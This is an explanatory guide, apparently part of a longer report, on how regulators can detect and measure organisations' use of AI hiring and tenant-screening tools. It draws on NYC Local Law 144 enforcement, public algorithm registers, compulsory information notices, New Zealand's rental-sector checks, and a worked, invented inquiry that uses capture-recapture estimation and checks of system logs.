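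*Null Compliance* puts the highest possible fine for a year of non-compliance at $547,500. If an employer sees a 1% chance that the city will notice, its expected fine is under $5,500, much less than the likely cost of defending a discrimination case. The published audits fit this reasoning, since nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the *Null Compliance* data had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers may have had innocent reasons for not posting or for removing audits, such as dropping the tool, but a regulator that treated the published audits as typical would think hiring software is much fairer than the auditors do.

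### What the Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's department received two complaints in that period. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by phoning the city's general helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

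However, misrouting can't be the main reason there were so few complaints. If three-quarters of real complaints had also been misrouted, the two received would imply that only about eight were made, in a city with millions of workers.

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem where the state auditors found at least 17. Its review covered only employers that had already published a bias audit, which were among those that had taken the law most seriously.

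*Null Compliance* states that the law gave the department no powers to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. Both may be partly right. The department could search websites and follow up leads from other agencies without special powers, but it would need legal authority to make an employer hand over internal records.

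The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to use interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documents in its reviews. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined, citing limited resources, to research why complaints were so few or to set up ways of finding breaches without them, and that it told the auditors it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department could not have had much evidence either way, because it had received only two complaints and had reviewed only employers that had published something.

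### Registers that public bodies fill in themselves

Governments have also told their own agencies to disclose the algorithms they use. New York City requires an annual report, and the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) covers 2025. Fifty-eight agencies took part, and 19 reported 86 tools between them, up from 55 a year earlier. The other 39, including the departments of buildings, finance and probation, reported none.

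The entries can be detailed. The city's child welfare agency describes a model that ranks families under investigation by the risk of severe harm to a child. The cases with the highest scores go to the agency's quality reviewers, who can look at about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, but neither they nor the investigators see the scores. A researcher would need to send several letters to learn that much from a private company.

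However, agencies decide for themselves what to list. A tool belongs in the report only if it analyses data with AI or similar methods, helps make decisions, and materially affects the public. An agency that regards a scoring tool as background information for its staff can leave it out. The rise from 55 tools to 86 may therefore reflect better reporting as much as new technology, especially since the number of agencies reporting any tools also rose, from 13 to 19.

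In a 2026 follow-up to an earlier audit, the State Comptroller found that New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city council has ordered a new office to assess agencies' tools and handle public complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but by September the city had announced little beyond six budgeted posts.

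Britain's register shows that making publication mandatory does little by itself. While publication was voluntary, public bodies produced fewer than ten records by late 2023. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use the standard. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025. The National Audit Office had found that 32 of the 87 government bodies that answered its 2023 survey (37%) were already using AI, most of them for more than office trials. Some of those uses fell outside the standard, which covers tools that influence decisions about the public or deal with it directly. Still, departments complied slowly with the requirement, which was a government policy that carried no fine.

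The Netherlands Court of Audit, which has a right to information, found a similar gap in 2024. It asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, of which only 5%, about 22, were in the public algorithm register. Registration was not yet required by law, and not every experiment belonged in the register. The Court also found that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

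### The EU's register and its later start

The EU's AI Act will create a larger register with legal force. Providers of high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring, credit and education, must enter them in an EU database before selling them. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems, and may not use one that its provider failed to register. This gives providers a commercial reason to comply, since they would otherwise lose public customers. Police, migration and border authorities register in a section that the public cannot see.

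The register excludes private deployers, but banks that use AI to assess creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life and health insurance will have to assess its effects on people's rights and notify the national authority of the result. Private employers that use hiring software have no equivalent duty, so regulators will still have to find most of them by other means.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a regulator that needs a list of high-risk systems has to compile its own.

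### When to stop asking and start requiring

A regulator should require answers when the missing ones could change its decision. Suppose it would propose new rules if more than 20 of 100 lenders let software refuse loans without review. Forty lenders answer a voluntary letter, and four of them do this. The true number could be from 4 to 64, so the regulator cannot yet decide. It then serves notices on the other 60, of which 57 reply and ten say yes. The total is now between 14 and 17, which is below the threshold. If the first round had found 25 such lenders, the regulator could have proposed the rules without serving notices.

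A regulator that can require answers can estimate AI use across all employers by questioning a random sample. Suppose it serves notices on a random 200 of 8,000 employers, 192 reply, and 58 of those use a certain tool. The share among all 8,000 is probably between about 23% and 40%, allowing for both chance and the eight that did not answer. A voluntary letter to all 8,000 with a 30% response rate would leave a range 70 percentage points wide, because any number of the employers that did not answer might use the tool. If each reply takes 20 hours, employers would spend about 4,000 hours answering the notices, compared with 48,000 answering the letter.

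The seriousness of the harm matters too. If a tool wrongly rejects 500 people a week, it will wrongly reject 3,000 more during six weeks of informal correspondence. The ICO can shorten the reply time for an information notice to as little as 24 hours in urgent cases.

A firm that declines every question may just be busy, so its refusal is weak grounds for a notice. The grounds are much stronger when the firm has answered freely except on one point, or when its account conflicts with its own records. The regulator can then demand only the missing item, and a narrow demand is quicker to answer and harder to evade than a general one.

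| What the regulator has found | What it can require |
|---|---|
| Silent firms could change its decision | A few tested questions, put to all of them or a random sample |
| A firm's account conflicts with other evidence | Named records for a stated period, such as the log of a hiring round |
| The firm doesn't know how its tool performs | A test by an independent expert |
| Only the supplier knows | Answers from the supplier, if the law reaches it |
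| Nobody can tell who the users are | A standing duty to register |

Regulators should use these powers only to ask about facts that the organisation can observe, because a legal penalty does not help an employer decide whether its recruiters have "meaningful" influence. A regulator can avoid this problem, which undermined Local Law 144, by requiring employers to report how many rejected applications a person opened.

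The regulator must also be able to check the answers. If it serves 500 notices but has staff to verify only 50 replies, it can choose those 50 at random and tell every recipient that it will do so. Each firm then has a 10% chance of being checked. If the penalty for lying is £1 million, the expected penalty for a false answer is up to £100,000, compared with close to zero if nobody checks.

Requiring answers can make firms less open. Once a compulsory notice arrives, lawyers tend to write the reply, and they answer only the question as worded. A firm that had been willing to show a regulator its recruiter's screen may stop, and other firms will hear about it. The regulator can limit the damage by asking only for facts it could not get otherwise.

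## Combining the sources in one inquiry

A regulator that saves its compulsory powers for a few narrow questions has to answer the rest from voluntary sources, none of which is enough alone. A survey may show roughly how many firms use a tool but not what happens to the people the tool rejects. A whistleblower may describe exactly what happens to them, but only at one firm.

| Source | That a practice exists | How common it is | How it works | Whom it harms | What firms conceal | Main bias | Cost | Speed |
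|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and meetings | Yes | No | Well | Partly | Sometimes, through old documents | Visible firms, and managers' view of their own process | Medium | Months |
| Survey of firms | Yes | Within a range, if the sample is random | Barely | No | Rarely | Who replies, and wrong answers | Low per firm | Months |
| Consensual audit | Yes | No | Very well | Partly | Often, in the areas agreed | Weak firms decline | High | Weeks per firm |
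| Sandbox | For new systems | No | Very well | Partly | Rarely | Confident firms apply | High | Six months or more |
| Survey of people affected | Partly | Only as far as people notice | No | Yes | Sometimes | People can't see the software | Medium | Weeks to months |
| Complaints | As a lead | No | No | In single cases | Sometimes | Depends on what people know | Low | Unpredictable |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, once checked | No | Well, for one firm | Partly | Best of all | Large firms with expert staff | Low to receive, high to check | Unpredictable |

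To find out what firms conceal, the regulator depends mostly on insiders and on documents that firms wrote before the inquiry began.

### New Zealand's checks on property managers

The ICO combined employers' accounts with public perception research in its hiring inquiry, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2026). New Zealand's privacy regulator has used a wider mix of sources in the rental market, where people who need a home are reluctant to complain. The regulator had received no direct complaints about how property managers handled renters' data, yet its guidance for the sector was among the most visited pages on its website. It suspected that breaches were more common than they appeared.

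The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Rental Sector Privacy Compliance Strategy* (2021) set out plans to review application forms every six months, covering the biggest companies and a random sample of small landlords. It also included yearly surveys of landlords and tenants, complaint investigations, and mystery shopping, in which researchers pose as customers. According to Landlords.co.nz (2021), the programme had an anonymous tip line for tenants as well.

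Consumer NZ's *Data Privacy in the Rental Sector* (2022) describes the mystery shopping that the consumer group ran with the regulator. In May 2022, callers posing as renters made 71 calls to 32 agencies and asked partway through how the agency would store their personal information. Almost a quarter of the agents lost interest at that point. Consumer NZ then asked renters on Instagram about their experiences, and in July it sent a questionnaire to the same 32 agencies. Eighteen replied, nine of them in full.

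Agents were careful to say "the right things", so a questionnaire alone would probably have missed the change in their manner. But the questionnaire showed that agencies were confused about the rules and relied on outside companies' application portals to keep them compliant, which the callers could not have learned. The renters' stories covered later stages of an application than the calls did. They came from people who chose to answer a question about agents wanting too much information, so they could not show how common the practice was. Consumer NZ recommended that the regulator consider its own inquiry to find out.

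### An invented inquiry into tenant screening

Suppose a regulator in another country wants to know how letting agencies use AI to assess tenants. Such tools can analyse credit scores, rental history and criminal records, according to *Tenant Application Screening*, a case study from RICS, the surveyors' professional body. The regulator has a register of all 2,000 agencies and a year to decide whether to issue guidance or propose new rules. It counts an agency as using AI if software scores or ranks applicants before a person chooses between them.

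In the first month, the regulator works quietly. Staff search providers' websites, privacy notices and old complaints, and save copies in case pages disappear once the industry hears of the inquiry. They find 80 agencies named in providers' case studies.

In the second and third months, the regulator invites renters to send dated emails and screenshots, and opens a confidential line for agency staff. Renters' evidence points to 60 agencies, 20 of which also appear in the case studies. Several renters also describe rejections that arrived within minutes, late at night, so the regulator decides to ask agencies what happens outside office hours.

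Next, staff phone 400 randomly chosen agencies with a few short questions. After repeated calls, 300 answer, and 72 of them use the software. The regulator then writes to 30 users: ten from the case studies, ten that renters named and ten that only the phone survey found. It needs the last ten to tell whether agencies that escape public notice use the software differently.

The regulator leaves audits until late in the inquiry because they are expensive and it now knows where it needs them. It invites 12 agencies whose answers conflict with other evidence to be audited, and seven accept. It also visits two providers, which can explain the scoring for dozens of agencies. It does not use a sandbox because the agencies bought products already on sale.

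### Estimating how many users nobody named

The case studies and renters' reports name 120 different agencies between them. Capture-recapture can estimate how many more there are. In its simplest form, as the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* explains, researchers mark the individuals in one sample, draw a second sample independently and count how many carry the mark. Here an agency is "marked" if a provider's case study names it:

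total users = (in case studies × in renters' reports) / (on both lists) = 80 × 60 / 20 = 240

The case studies cover 80 agencies, including 20, or a third, of the 60 that renters named. If they also cover a third of all users, there are 240 users in total, and 120 of them are on neither list. The overlap is small, so chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 170 to 310.

*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) sets out the main assumptions. The population must not change between the lists. If 20 of the agencies in the case studies dropped their software before renters reported, and renters named none of them, the correct estimate is 60 × 60 / 20, or 180. The regulator must also identify every agency that appears on both lists. If it misses four matches because agencies trade under several names, the correct overlap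 is 24 and the correct estimate is 200.

The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one does not make an agency more or less likely to be on the other. The two lists are not enough to confirm this, and it is probably false here, because providers like to advertise well-known customers, and large agencies also turn down more renters, who then report them. The lists therefore overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that such dependence is common in public health data.

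One remedy is to make a separate estimate for each size of agency:

| | Large agencies | Small agencies | All, ignoring size |
|---|---|---|---|
| In case studies | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| In renters' reports | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| On both lists | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Estimated users | 100 | 360 | 240 |

The separate estimates add up to 460, almost twice the original figure. But the small agencies' estimate rests on only two matches. With three matches it would be 240 and the total 340, and with one it would be 720 and the total 820.

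Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. This would happen if providers mostly advertised agencies for expensive flats, whose applicants are seldom rejected. Checking whether two lists are dependent requires a third source. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of French health databases, recommends using at least three sources.

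The phone survey provides an estimate that does not depend on publicity. If none of the 100 agencies that did not respond use the software, 18% of the 400 surveyed use it. If all of them do, the figure is 43%. That means 360 to 860 of the 2,000 agencies use it, or about 285 to 960 after allowing for sampling error. This range includes 460 but not the original estimate of 240.

The survey can also serve as the second list. If 18 of the 72 users it found are among the 120 named agencies, then the named agencies make up a quarter of users, which implies a total of 480. This estimate may still be too low if agencies that let providers advertise them are also more likely to answer the phone survey.

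The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has used capture-recapture to estimate deaths on all-terrain vehicles away from public roads. It matched death certificates with reports from newspapers, consumers and lawyers. Those lists are probably closer to independent than the tenant lists, because a doctor or coroner completes a death certificate whether or not a newspaper covers the accident. *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2014) applied related methods to cartels that the European Commission had uncovered, and estimated that less than a fifth of firms in cartels are found.

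Using more lists does not remove the need for judgement. The UK government's estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery drew on six lists. Silverman (2019), who had produced the estimate, found in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* that a small proportion of the possible statistical models gave rather different answers. The way a model treated links between the lists could change the result substantially. A regulator should therefore publish estimates under several assumptions.

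### When agreement is weak evidence

If press stories, providers' case studies and a database of AI incidents all suggest that only large agencies use screening software, the regulator has little more evidence than any one of them would provide, because all three miss small agencies for much the same reason. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared AI incidents with companies' disclosures, reports that incident databases rely on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking organisations.

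Sources from a single firm can also share an error. Suppose compliance officers are wrong about their own firm's process 30% of the time. If one officer writes the reply to the regulator, the survey answer and the privacy notice, all three will agree, but there is a 30% chance that all three are wrong. If three officers each wrote one and made their mistakes independently, that chance would be less than 3%.

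Epidemiologists call the better approach triangulation, which Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) define in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* as combining approaches whose main biases are unrelated. Applying several statistical methods to the same data does not qualify, because the same errors affect every result. Lawlor and colleagues recommend stating which way each approach is likely to err and, ideally, including some that err in opposite directions.

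In the tenant inquiry, agencies probably understate how often they reject applications that no person has read, while renters may overstate it because they take any quick rejection as a sign of automation. If agencies' answers suggest that 40% of rejections were made this way and renters' reports suggest 50%, the true figure is probably between the two. This estimate holds only if both figures cover the same agencies and period, and if the regulator is right about the direction of each bias.

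### When firms report human review and staff deny it

One agency with 40 branches replies that "a lettings manager reviews every application". Two of its employees have reported on the confidential line that nobody opens applications with a score below 500.

The regulator first checks whether the two accounts cover the same thing, since the director may be describing the written procedure and the employees may know only their own branch. It then works out what the records should show under each account. They should show that someone opened every low-scoring application before the agency rejected it if the director is right, and that hardly anyone did if the employees are right.

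To check the employees' account against the director's reply, the regulator needs records that neither side created for the inquiry. It asks all 30 agencies for their system logs from the same past month, so that the request does not expose the employees. In that month the employees' agency received 900 applications, of which 600 scored below 500. Staff opened 45 of those 600 before rejection, all in three branches. The employees were right about their own branches, and the director's reply was true of three branches at most.

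Before reaching a conclusion, the regulator shows the agency these figures and asks for an explanation, since managers could have read the applications on paper or in another system. It should not side with the employees just because there are two of them, or settle on a vague compromise such as "some human review takes place". If the agency has no log and won't supply other records, the regulator can formally demand those records or report that it could not resolve the conflict.

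The log can show that the director's reply was wrong but not that the director knew it. To find concealment, the regulator needs evidence of that knowledge, such as an email sent before the reply in which a manager complained that nobody was reading low-scoring applications.

The regulator can then check the other agencies for the same fault. Twenty-four of the 30 had replied that a person reviews every application, and 20 of those supply logs. The logs from 13 of these agencies show that staff left some low-scoring applications unopened. The regulator reports the four agencies that supplied no logs as unchecked.

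### Wording the findings

CPSC reports its counts separately from its estimates. CPSC's *Annual Report* (2003) on all-terrain vehicles described the deaths reported to the agency as "a minimum count" and gave separate estimates that allowed for unreported deaths. It also marked recent years as incomplete. The count for 2002 was 357 at the end of that year and had reached 547 by CPSC's 2018 report. A regulator should likewise date its counts and publish the number of cases it knows about separately from its estimate of the total.

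The verb in a finding should show how the regulator knows it. "Told us" fits an unchecked reply, "we saw" fits a document or demonstration, and "we estimate" should appear with its assumptions.

| Evidence in the tenant inquiry | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Case studies and renters' reports | "We found signs of use at 120 agencies, and there are probably more" | "120 agencies use the software" |
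| Capture-recapture by size | "We estimate about 460 users, assuming the lists are independent among agencies of similar size" | "460 agencies use the software" |
| Replies to letters | "24 of the 30 agencies told us that a person reviews every application" | "24 of the 30 agencies review every application" |
| System logs | "In 13 of the 20 logs we checked, staff had left some low-scoring applications unopened" | "Most agencies reject people unseen" |
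| An audit that found no fault | "We found no fault in the areas we examined in May" | "The agency complies with the law" |

Some evidence cannot be used to estimate how often something happens. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes and do not measure how often failures occur. The same warning applies to complaints and whistleblowers' reports.

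Percentages need the most care because people repeat them without the explanation, as the Treasury Committee apparently did with the 2024 finance survey. The regulator should therefore give the number of respondents in the same sentence as the result, for example "72 of the 300 agencies that answered" instead of "24% of agencies".
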